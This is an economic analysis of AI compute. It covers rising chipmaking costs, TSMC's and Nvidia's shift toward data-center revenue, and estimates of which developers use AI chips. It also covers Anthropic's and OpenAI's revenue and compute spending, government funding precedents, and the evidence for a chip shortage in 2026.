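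AI researchers avoided much of this expense. Most computers already had a GPU for drawing images on the screen, so other customers had paid to develop it. Nvidia had also created CUDA, a programming language that made GPUs easier to use for other work. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network that ran on GPUs, won a major image-recognition contest with an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 25.8% for the best entry a year earlier. Every later winner that Thompson and Spanuth knew of also used GPUs.

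### Factories that cost more each year

Specialized chips still come from the same kinds of factories as CPUs, and leading-edge factories, which use the newest manufacturing process, were becoming very expensive. In 2017 a new one cost roughly $7 billion to build and equip, according to an industry estimate that Thompson and Spanuth cite. Developing the process cost roughly another $7 billion. Factory costs had risen 11% a year over 25 years, or 13% including process development, while the chip market grew only 5% a year between 1996 and 2016. At those rates, the combined cost of the factory and process development doubles relative to the size of the market every nine or ten years.

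The number of manufacturers with a leading-edge factory fell from 25 in 2002–2003 to four by 2014–2016: Intel, Samsung, GlobalFoundries and TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, which makes chips that other companies design. GlobalFoundries announced in 2018 that it would not develop the next manufacturing process.

The remaining manufacturers could pay more because each had a larger share of the market. If all manufacturers had been the same size, the average share would have risen from 4% to 25%, an increase of about 14% a year. Together with market growth, that would have more than covered the rising costs. But market shares could not keep growing this way for long. If three equal producers became one, the tripling of its share would offset about 15 more years of rising costs.

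Intel had less to gain from its rivals' departure because it already dominated the market. Over about a decade, its spending on research and factories rose from 60% of its direct production costs to more than 100%. In 2016 it went from introducing a new manufacturing process every two years to every three. A slower schedule saves money but gives PC owners less reason to upgrade.

### From PCs to phones to AI

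PC sales funded much of leading-edge chipmaking through Intel, which earned most of its revenue from its newest processors. Sales of PC processors grew by an average of 9% a year between 2000 and 2010, but by 2017 companies were selling five times as many smartphones as PCs.

TSMC gained from this change because it made phone chips for companies such as Apple. In the last quarter of 2019, smartphones brought in 53% of its revenue (TSMC earnings call, 2020) and high-performance computing 29% (StatementDog's transcript of the same call, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2019 Q4 法說會逐字稿*). By 2025, high-performance computing had reached 58% (Manufacturing Dive).

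These figures exaggerate the change a little. Phone chip sales were especially strong in the last quarter of 2019, up 16% from the quarter before. TSMC also counts PCs, tablets, game consoles and mobile-network equipment as high-performance computing, so not all of the 58% comes from data centers.

TSMC's annual report for 2025 lists two unnamed customers that each provided more than a tenth of its revenue. Sales to one more than doubled that year, and its share of revenue rose from 12% to 19%. This increase accounted for about 41% of TSMC's revenue growth. Sales to the other rose only 3%, and its share fell from 22% to 17%. The pattern would fit Nvidia as the faster-growing customer and Apple as the other.

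Nvidia once sold its GPUs mainly for graphics. Its data center revenue more than quadrupled between 2015 and 2017, and about half of those sales were for deep learning, the kind of AI that AlexNet had made popular. In November 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, up from $57.0 billion a year earlier. Data centers accounted for $107.6 billion of that, or about 93%, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

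secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's regulatory filing, gives a more detailed breakdown. The figures for 2025 follow from the growth rates that Nvidia reported.

| Source of Nvidia's revenue | Quarter to October 2025 | Quarter to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | About $35 billion | $60.1 billion |
| Other data center customers | About $16 billion | $47.5 billion |
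| Edge computing (devices outside data centers) | About $6 billion | $8.2 billion |
| Total | $57.0 billion | $115.8 billion |

Data centers already provided about 90% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, so the shift was mostly complete by then. Sales for other devices still grew by 42% in a year, but data center sales grew by 110%.

### Why data centers can use more speed

A person writing a letter gains almost nothing from a processor that is ten times as fast, because the computer spends most of its time waiting for the next keystroke. But a data center owner can use that processor to serve ten times as many people.

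Suppose 1,000 people each need a processor for 1% of the day, or about 14 minutes, at random times. If each has a computer, they own 1,000 processors that are idle 99% of the time. On average, only ten people would need a processor at any moment, and the number would very rarely exceed 20, so 20 shared processors in a data center could replace the 1,000 separate ones. The real saving would be smaller because many people work the same hours, but a data center can also serve people in different time zones or run less urgent jobs at night.

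Heavier use makes expensive chips easier to afford. Few people would pay $40,000 for a chip they use 1% of the time, or about 14 minutes a day. A chip that runs for half the day does 50 times as much work, so its owner can spread the price further.

Sharing reduces the number of chips that people need, so total demand grows only if there is enough new work for data centers to do. Google expected such growth in 2013. According to Thompson and Spanuth, it estimated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data center capacity to run the neural networks that recognized their speech. That much use would hardly have justified a new computer for any one user, but Google had so many users that it justified spending tens of millions of dollars to develop a specialized chip, the Tensor Processing Unit.

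Data centers can also divide a single job among many chips. A developer training an AI model can use thousands of chips to finish sooner or train a larger model, while a word processor gains little from extra chips. The number of chips that can usefully share a job is limited because they have to exchange results and some steps have to wait for others, but that number is far higher than one person could use at home.

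Electricity gives data centers another reason to upgrade. If a site can draw only a fixed amount of power, chips that do twice as much work per watt double the computing it can do. An operator may therefore replace chips that still work, while a PC owner would barely notice the saving on the electricity bill. Thompson and Spanuth found that work per watt was improving almost five times as fast in supercomputers with specialized processors as in those without.

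Overshoot is still possible in a data center. If the amount of work stopped growing, an operator whose new chips were twice as fast would need to buy only half as many. The operator would still value the extra speed because it would save money, whereas many PC owners had no use for it.

### Did the leading edge shrink to one producer?

In their 2018 working paper, Thompson and Spanuth calculated that the leading edge could support only one manufacturer by some time between 2026 and 2032. They assumed that leading-edge chips earned 30% of the industry's $343 billion in annual revenue, or about $103 billion, and that each new process needed one factory every two years. If costs kept rising by 13% a year, they would equal all leading-edge revenue in 2026 with no market growth, or in 2032 with growth of 5% a year.

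They did not expect this to happen. They argued that the trends could not continue and that manufacturers would have to slow down sharply within about ten years.

The dates may have been too early even on the paper's own assumptions. To reach $103 billion by 2026, annual costs would have had to start at around $30 billion. But a $7 billion factory and a similar sum for the process, spread over two years, come to only $7 billion a year. From that starting point, costs would not have matched revenue until about 2039, even if the market didn't grow.

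By late 2026, TSMC was very strong but still had competition. In October, analysts asked its chief executive, C.C. Wei, why some competitors were adopting the newest lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips, earlier than TSMC, which planned to do so in 2030. Wei replied that adopting them later would not put the company at a disadvantage, according to 张's Chinese report on the earnings call, *台积电法说会*. Elon Musk's planned chip factory, Terafab, may also enter the business. TSMC was in talks with Terafab about using some of its capacity.

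The forecast was based on market growth of no more than 5% a year. TSMC's revenue grew 32% in 2025, and in October 2026 the company expected growth of about 44% for the year. It planned to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on factories and equipment in 2026 and had nearly 25 construction projects under way. A factory that cost $7 billion in 2017 would cost about $21 billion in 2026 if its price had risen 13% a year, and TSMC's budget could pay for about three at that price.

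TSMC could easily afford this. It kept 51.1% of its third-quarter revenue of $46.7 billion as net profit, according to the Korean news report *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026). Its gross margin slipped from the previous quarter as it shipped more chips made with its newest process, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026), but it was still 66.4%.

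The predicted slowdown has been mild so far. New generations of chipmaking processes now come about every three years instead of every two. Chipmakers name each process after a length in nanometers, with smaller numbers for newer processes. TSMC was selling 7-nanometer chips by 2018, and a 5-nanometer generation came next. Volume production began at 3 nanometers in 2022 and at 2 nanometers in 2025. TSMC plans to reach the next generation, A14, in 2028.

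Many of the experts Thompson and Spanuth interviewed doubted that processes smaller than 7 nanometers would be profitable. By the third quarter of 2026, processes of 5 nanometers or smaller brought in 69% of TSMC's wafer revenue, its income from making the chips themselves. Thompson and Spanuth correctly predicted that AI would move to specialized chips, but they didn't foresee that AI customers would spend enough to pay for new factories, including some that other customers also use.

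### What if the AI buyers spend less?

Chip progress used to depend on millions of households and businesses, which did not all stop buying at once. It now depends much more on a few companies. Hyperscalers provided 52% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2026, and TSMC's two largest customers provided 36% of its revenue in 2025. Many of these buyers are betting that people will pay for AI. If they lost confidence at the same time, Nvidia and TSMC could quickly lose a large part of their orders.

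Such a slump could slow the growth of training compute because developers would buy fewer chips and manufacturers would have less money to invest, so later chips might improve more slowly. If spending stayed flat and performance per dollar rose by only 25% a year, developers would need more than ten years to afford ten times as much compute, instead of almost six at the current rate of improvement.

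A slump would take years to affect chip quality, because Nvidia can design new chips for processes that TSMC has already developed. TSMC expects to begin trial production of its A14 process in 2027, so a slump that year would be more likely to delay the process after A14.

TSMC could also absorb a large fall in sales. A drop of about 31% from its expected 2026 revenue would return it to its 2025 level, and in 2025 it brought 2-nanometer chips into production and was already developing its A14 process. Research took only 6.5% of its revenue that year. Factories cost much more, but TSMC could postpone some without giving up the next process.

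Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, according to secwatch.observer. Its gross margin of 74.8% implies that the products it sold that quarter cost it about $29 billion, so the commitments equal more than three years of costs at that rate. They make sense if sales keep growing quickly, but if sales fell, Nvidia might have to pay for parts and factory capacity it didn't need, or persuade its suppliers to change the contracts.

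Phones would be the most obvious replacement for lost AI orders, since TSMC still makes the processors for high-end phones with its newest processes. But the phone market is in a poor position to replace them, partly because of the memory shortage. A fall in AI spending would ease that shortage and make phones cheaper to produce. Even then, phone makers would need a good reason to buy far more leading-edge chips than they did when phones were TSMC's largest market.

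## Who pays for AI compute, and how much rests on paying customers?

A few companies buy most AI chips, but they often aren't the ones that use the chips or ultimately fund them. Microsoft, for example, rents chips to OpenAI, which can pay the rent with money from its investors. To find out how much compute depends on paying customers, we need to know who uses the chips and where those users get their money.

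### Who uses the chips

Some of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were not yet installed. About 16 million were working by then if data centers took three months to install a chip, or about 12 million if they took six months, according to Epoch AI.

No public record shows who was using the AI chips. OpenAI's compute is the easiest to estimate because the company disclosed the power capacity of its data centers, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI converted the later figure into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, based on the power needs of the Nvidia chips that OpenAI was probably renting. This estimate can be checked against OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025, reportedly $16 billion. If its compute grew steadily through the year, OpenAI paid about $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent, which is a plausible rental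 price.

The other estimates are less certain. One power figure for Anthropic, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from an internal memo at OpenAI, its main rival. For Google and Meta, analysts know roughly how many chips the parent company owns but not how many its frontier AI laboratory uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore gives a range for each developer, with a 90% chance that the true number falls inside it:

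| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, end of 2025 | 90% range | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
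| All five | 6.13 million | | 38% |

This fits Epoch AI's conclusion that the five leading developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. But if only 12 million chips were working, the same total would be 51% of them, so the conclusion depends partly on how quickly data centers install new chips. The table also leaves out the chips that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Those could add up to about 5% of the world total.

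Many of the other chips run systems that recommend online content and advertisements. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, and outside analysts estimated in mid-2025 that about half of its AI compute went to recommending posts and advertisements, which would be roughly a million. Google assigns about half of its AI compute to its cloud business, which leaves about 2 million working H100-equivalents for DeepMind and for internal uses such as recommendations. The split between those two is unclear because DeepMind's models also run on some of the cloud share. If those models used between none and half of the cloud share, Google's other internal uses had between 0.4 million and 1.4 million. Those uses and Meta's recommendation systems would together have used about 9% to 15% of the world's working AI chips.

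The remaining 45% or so is the least well documented. It includes smaller developers, companies that run open-weight models (which anyone can download), and cloud customers who use AI for images, sound, biology or robotics. Epoch AI has not tried to estimate each group's share.

These shares have probably shifted since then. Broadcom's shipments of Google's Tensor Processing Units alone reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, an eighth of all the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. The leading developers were also taking over chips from others. For example, Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data center, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI.

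### What customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 and $6.5 billion a year later. That total reached $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August, according to *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the six leading Chinese AI companies earned about a tenth as much as these two.

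Annualized revenue can mislead because it projects a short period's sales over a whole year and companies choose when to announce it, so quarterly sales are more reliable. OpenAI's sales were $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $6.7 billion in the second, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. The second figure equals about $27 billion a year. You and Bye report that OpenAI's annualized revenue exceeded $40 billion by August, which would require sales to grow by about half in roughly three months. That is possible, because OpenAI released new models in July and its revenue from business customers grew 32% that month.

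Anthropic published detailed accounts in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. An amended filing in November showed revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

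Anthropic and OpenAI count sales through cloud providers differently. Suppose a customer pays Amazon $100 to use a model, and Amazon keeps $20. Anthropic would record $100 of revenue and treat the $20 as a cost, while OpenAI would record only the $80 it received. This inflates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's, as You and Bye note.

Counting the cloud platforms' share of sales as revenue probably doesn't account for Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. Anthropic spent $3.17 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). If that sum includes everything the platforms kept, subtracting it would lower revenue by at most 19%. Anthropic's second-quarter sales would still have exceeded $9 billion, compared with OpenAI's $6.7 billion.

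Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% to 47% in the third quarter, and the slowdown looks sharper within the quarter. Its annualized revenue had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July, and the quarter's total implies an average of only about $70 billion for August and September.

Price cuts explain little of Anthropic's slower growth. Together with contractual discounts, they reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Without them, sales would have grown 52% instead of 47%. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz blamed a run of Claude models that were weak compared with OpenAI's, and also mentioned claims that customers use less AI in summer (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

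Demand for Claude's coding product may also be approaching saturation, a possibility raised in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026). One quarter of results is not enough to tell. But OpenAI's business sales were accelerating in July, so at least some of Anthropic's slowdown could come from customers switching to a competitor, which would not reduce total demand for compute.

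### Coding agents and their users

ChatGPT made OpenAI a large business in 2023, but coding agents have driven more recent growth. A coding agent uses an AI model to write software, run it, read the errors and try again with little supervision. Each step is a separate request to the model, so one task can use far more compute than a chatbot's answer. You and Bye suggest that these agents crossed a threshold of usefulness around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) attributes Anthropic's success in 2026 to its coding agent, Claude Code.

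Most of the money comes from businesses that pay for what they use. They provided about $13.1 billion, or 80%, of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). By the end of September, about 250 customers had each spent at least $10 million over the previous year, and more than 11,900 had spent at least $100,000.

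Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier were spending nine times as much. Its total revenue in the third quarter was about 12 times that of a year before. If Anthropic calculates retention across all its customers, about three-quarters of that revenue came from customers it already had a year earlier.

This kind of growth can continue without new customers, since an engineer can always give agents more work. But most of these customers have not promised to keep buying. Many contracts let them cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had contracts for about $10.8 billion of sales it had yet to deliver, less than it sold in that quarter.

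OpenAI has a different mix of customers. About a billion people use its products, and hundreds of millions of them pay nothing. These free users add to OpenAI's need for compute without directly paying for it, although some may later subscribe or bring ChatGPT into their workplace. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told investors that businesses now provide most of the company's revenue.

### What the revenue covers

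Anthropic's nearly $10 billion of spending on compute in the third quarter of 2026 was well below its revenue:

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 72% |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% |

(The third-quarter spending comes from Sacra, a research company. The first two follow from the half-year total and the second-quarter share.)

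In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue, so investors were paying for most of its compute. By 2026, customers could pay for all of it. Compute spending rose again as a share of revenue in the third quarter because Anthropic rented $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts, at much higher prices than in its long-term deals. As a result, its compute grew less than its spending.

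OpenAI depends far more on investors. In 2025 it had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. In the second quarter of 2026, its total costs were about $19 billion and its operating loss was $12.3 billion, so customers paid for only about 35% of its costs. The loss is close to the $12.5 billion a quarter that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026, so in effect investors were paying for its compute and customers for its staff and other costs.

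The research firm Exponential View put the industry's annualized revenue from generative AI at about $175 billion in June 2026. AI capital expenditure was approaching $1 trillion a year, more than five times as much. This comparison overstates the gap, because chips last for several years and some of them serve advertising, but current customers still could not have paid for the buildout alone.

### Serving customers and doing research

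Only a minority of Anthropic's compute runs Claude for customers. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, puts the share below a third for the first half of 2026. Kahn reports that serving customers cost $2.4 billion, which would be about 27% of the $8.95 billion compute bill. That leaves about $6.5 billion, mostly for experiments and for training new models. (Kahn also gives $9.7 billion for research computing, but that exceeds the entire compute bill, so it must include other research costs such as salaries.)

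Anthropic's cost of serving customers has fallen quickly relative to its revenue. The cost rose 135% in a year while revenue rose 1,300%, which implies that Anthropic spent about 88 cents on serving customers for each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025 and about 15 cents in the first half of 2026. In the first half of 2026, customers paid $13.9 billion more than it cost to serve them, which is over twice what Anthropic spent on its other compute.

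Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, after using a larger share for research the year before. If a unit of compute cost the same for both uses, each would account for $8 billion of OpenAI's $16 billion cloud bill. Its $13 billion in revenue would cover inference and leave $5 billion, which would not be enough to pay for the research compute, even before the cost of researchers.

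Serving customers takes about a quarter of Anthropic's compute and perhaps half of OpenAI's. Customers' payments, and money from investors who hope those payments will grow, support the rest. If usage stopped growing, the developers would not need to cut research immediately, but they would have to find someone willing to pay to expand it.

### What advertising could support

Meta and Google can profit from AI chips without selling any AI. Better recommendations keep people on Instagram or YouTube longer, so the companies can show them more advertisements. If sales of chatbots and coding agents stalled, this demand for chips would remain mostly intact.

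But these systems probably use no more than about 15% of the world's AI chips, so their use would have to grow several-fold to replace demand from the leading developers. Advertisers also have limited budgets. Once a feed predicts people's interests well, extra compute has to keep improving the predictions enough to cover its cost.

Advertising profits can also pay for frontier AI. The labs at Google and Meta used about 16% of working AI chips at the end of 2025, and the two companies could keep funding them through a few years of poor AI sales. But in June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital expenditure at five hyperscalers, including Google and Meta, would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, so advertising alone could not keep multiplying the labs' budgets.

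### How long investors could pay

Investors have already given Anthropic enough money to expand for several years even if its sales stop growing. If revenue stayed at the third quarter's rate, the company would take in about $68 billion a year. Its contracts, mostly for compute, require payments of $69.8 billion by the end of September 2027, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Another $378 billion is due between then and the end of 2030, or about $116 billion a year. Salaries and other cash costs add about $14 billion a year.

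On these assumptions, Anthropic would fall short by about $16 billion in the first year and $62 billion in each later year. At the end of September 2026 it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover these shortfalls until late 2029. By then its annual compute spending would be almost three times the third-quarter rate, with no growth in sales.

Anthropic could renegotiate contracts or sublet capacity long before the money ran out, and its directors might not want to spend the company's last reserves on a service with flat sales. But the calculation shows that a well-funded developer can keep growing for about three years after demand stalls.

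Anthropic could also sell more shares. Investors reportedly valued it at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion before its planned listing. At that valuation, selling 5% of the company would raise $75 billion to $100 billion, enough for roughly two years of compute at the third-quarter rate. But the valuation depends on expectations of rapid growth, and a long stall would lower it just when the company needed the money.

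OpenAI is less able to withstand flat sales, because it already needs about $50 billion a year from investors to cover its operating losses. Some shareholders were disappointed even when its sales grew 18% in a single quarter. Flat sales would presumably disappoint them much more, unless OpenAI could persuade them that a far more capable system was close.

Some investors also have reasons to fund Anthropic beyond its profits. Amazon and Google own stakes in the company, rent it chips and sell its models through their cloud platforms. When either invests in Anthropic, some of the money can come back as rent. This makes it easier to finance more compute, but it doesn't add a customer from outside the industry. If Anthropic's sales stalled, Amazon and Google could lose rent, resale income and the value of their stakes at the same time.

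### The developers' own appetite for compute

AI developers are becoming heavy users of their own models. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers, was doubling about every month in the fall of 2026. At that pace it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so it will have to slow. The measure overstates what the agents cost OpenAI, since customer prices normally include a margin. But the growth suggests that researchers find the agents valuable, and the number of experiments they could run has no obvious limit.

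Anthropic is relying on this too. In Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, the core of its business plan is automated AI research, in which models help build better models. In the amended filing, Anthropic warns that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of AI dramatically speeding up progress.

If sales stalled, automated research could use every chip that customers left idle. Moving all the compute that served customers into research would have raised Anthropic's research compute by about a third in the first half of 2026 and doubled OpenAI's in 2025. Neither company would do this, since it would give up all its revenue, but even a partial shift could free enough compute for a larger training run.

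Internal use can keep chips in use, but it brings in no cash. When OpenAI's researchers run an agent, someone else still has to pay for the electricity and the next data center. Automated research would sustain growth only if it ended the stall in sales by producing models that customers wanted to buy, made compute much cheaper to use, or gave investors a reason to wait longer.

### Governments and the first integrated circuits

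Governments have carried a chip industry before. An integrated circuit puts many electronic components on one piece of silicon, and the first ones were too expensive for most businesses. The US military and the space agency NASA wanted them anyway, because the guidance computers in Minuteman II missiles and Apollo spacecraft had to be small, light and reliable. The economist John Tilton compiled the figures in *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971):

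| Year | US production of integrated circuits | Share for military and space use | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | 100% | $50.00 |
| 1964 | $41 million | 85% | $18.50 |
| 1966 | $148 million | 53% | $5.05 |
| 1968 | $312 million | 37% | $2.33 |

At first the government bought all the chips. Its orders gave manufacturers experience and paid for production lines, and the average price of a chip fell by 95% in six years. Chips then became cheap enough for businesses to use in computers and other equipment. By 1968 businesses were buying about $197 million worth a year, compared with the government's $115 million.

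The government's share fell even though its purchases grew almost 30-fold. It never had to support a large industry alone, because commercial buyers arrived within a few years. This is good evidence that a government can create a market for a promising chip that nobody else will buy, but weaker evidence about whether a government could replace customers in an already enormous market.

The $115 million of 1968 was about 0.012% of US economic output. The same share of today's economy would be around $4 billion, or 0.4% of the nearly $1 trillion a year that companies were spending on AI chips and data centers in 2026. Early government contracts with AI developers were even smaller. In July 2025, the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

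A government could spend far more if it treated AI as a national project. At its peak in 1966, NASA's budget was about 0.7% of US output, most of it for the race to the Moon. An equivalent program today would cost about $240 billion a year, roughly a quarter of worldwide AI capital expenditure in 2026. That would pay for the $200 billion cluster that Epoch AI's trend implies for 2030, so one government could keep the largest training runs growing even if it couldn't support the whole industry.

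Congress would have to approve the money for a government AI compute program. It funded Apollo because the United States was competing with the Soviet Union, and rivalry with China could provide a similar motive. But NASA's budget began to fall before the first Moon landing, so a government program might keep the largest training runs growing for several years without permanently replacing paying customers.

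## Is AI compute now held back by demand or by supply?

For most of 2026, companies wanted more AI chips than they could get, so supply held back the growth of compute. By late November the shortage was easing. Rents for several kinds of chip had slipped from their peaks, and some AI developers were trying to rent out servers they no longer needed. But memory chips and electricity were still scarce, and at least one large chip-rental company had little capacity left to sell for 2027.

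### How to tell a shortage from weak demand

Suppose data centers have a million chips to rent. If customers want 1.2 million at the current price, the owners can raise the price until some customers give up, or keep the price and let customers wait. If customers want only 800,000, the owners have to cut the price or leave chips idle.

| What to look at | If supply is short | If demand is short |
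|---|---|---|
| Rental prices | Rise, even for old chips | Fall faster than better chips would explain |
| Customers | Wait, or accept usage limits | Get capacity at once |
| Installed chips | Nearly all in use | Idle, or offered to other users |
| Orders | Placed years ahead | Cancelled or not renewed |

Falling rental prices alone don't show that demand for chips is weakening. Prices fall when demand drops, but they also fall when manufacturers deliver a lot of new chips, and then customers rent more chips than before. Old chips also lose value as better ones arrive. If computing speed per dollar improves by 1.49× a year, the rent on an existing chip should fall by about a third each year even without a drop in demand.

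### Rental prices

The hourly rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, which draws on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. At the normal rate of decline, the rent would have fallen to about $1.44. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed to two or three years earlier.

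SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, also helps arrange rentals, so it has an interest in a busy market. But its figures fit the rise of about 30% that Epoch AI reported for the first months of 2026. In mid-October, an index of actual transactions put the H100's rental price at $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was higher, at $3.53, but advertised prices are less reliable because owners seldom update them and customers often negotiate.

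Newer chips also became more expensive to rent. Rents for Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 rose 48% from late August to late November, according to Parekh (2026) in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*.

Rents for some chips then fell. On November 24, the rent for a B300, a more powerful Blackwell chip, was 24% below its mid-October peak. The H200, an older chip, was 16% below its November peak, and the B200 was about 9% below, according to the Taiwanese news report *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (自由時報, 2026). Normal aging would lower a chip's rent by only about 5% in six weeks, so the market for B300s had clearly loosened.

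In the week to November 28, the B300's rental price fell another 5.7% to $10.85 an hour, but the B200's rose 4.7% to $9.52, and prices for the H100 and H200 also rose, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

### Usage limits and outages

Prices understate a shortage if companies ration their services instead of charging more. In the spring, Lennart Heim, who studies AI compute, said in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* that he thought developers preferred to ration.

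In late March, some of Claude's heaviest users were reaching their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. Anthropic made subscribers' allowances run down faster at busy times and stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. The busy period lasted from 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. Eastern time on weekdays, according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch*. Frequent outages pushed some business customers to competitors. OpenAI introduced daily limits for some subscribers and dropped its video generator, Sora, partly to free up compute.

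Usage limits alone are weak evidence of a shortage. A subscriber who uses a model ten times as much as another costs roughly ten times as much to serve but pays the same monthly fee, so a developer might set limits even if it had chips to spare. Tighter limits at busy hours are better evidence, because they help the developer most when it is running out of chips at those hours.

Anthropic had also been cautious about buying compute. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that buying too much could bankrupt the company if demand fell short, and indicated that he would rather lose some customers for a while than take that risk, according to Axios. By the spring, Anthropic could not quickly get more compute. SemiAnalysis found that buyers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

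### The Colossus 1 rental

In May, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis owned by a competitor, xAI, which was by then part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. The site had more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s.

Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for compute at Colossus 1 and part of a second site, Colossus 2, more than it had spent on compute in all of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If that sum covered only Colossus 1, each H100-equivalent would cost about $5.70 an hour, nearly three times what OpenAI paid in 2025. Including Colossus 2 lowers the rate, but even if the second site doubled the number of chips, Anthropic would have paid about $2.85 an hour, over 40% more than OpenAI.

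SpaceX could spare the chips because it had struggled to use them for its own model, Grok. When it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers, it ran into communication delays and mismatched chips, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). So the deal is good evidence of a shortage at Anthropic, but it also shows that a company can buy far more chips than it can use well.

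### Order backlogs and busy chips

A backlog is the value of services that customers have signed for but the seller hasn't yet delivered. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, had a backlog of about $132.5 billion at the end of the third quarter, equal to nine years of revenue at that quarter's rate. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, said the company was "largely sold out through 2027". *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) puts Oracle's backlog at $664 billion, about seven times the revenue Oracle expected for its 2027 fiscal year. Downing reported that Anthropic alone had signed roughly $800 billion of long-term chip contracts.

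These contracts show what customers expect to need. Some of the largest customers are developers that still depend on investors, so a seller may never collect the full amount.

Chip usage rates give more direct evidence. Thoelcke reports that Oracle had 97.9% of its GPUs in use and renewed expiring contracts at 20% higher prices. CoreWeave's prices for Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100, and for the even older Ampere chips rose 30% to 50% in one quarter. These increases are strong evidence of a shortage, because few customers would pay more for an old chip if they could easily get a new one.

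Oracle's 97.9% probably counts all the chips that customers have rented, including any that sit idle. Customers who fear losing access may keep paying for chips they barely use. In the spring, SemiAnalysis found that customers were keeping on-demand chips, which they could have returned at short notice, despite price increases.

### Memory, packaging and power

Supply has been growing quickly even during the shortage. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5× a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. In June, JPMorgan estimated that AI chip shipments would rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027, but buyers wanted more chips than that.

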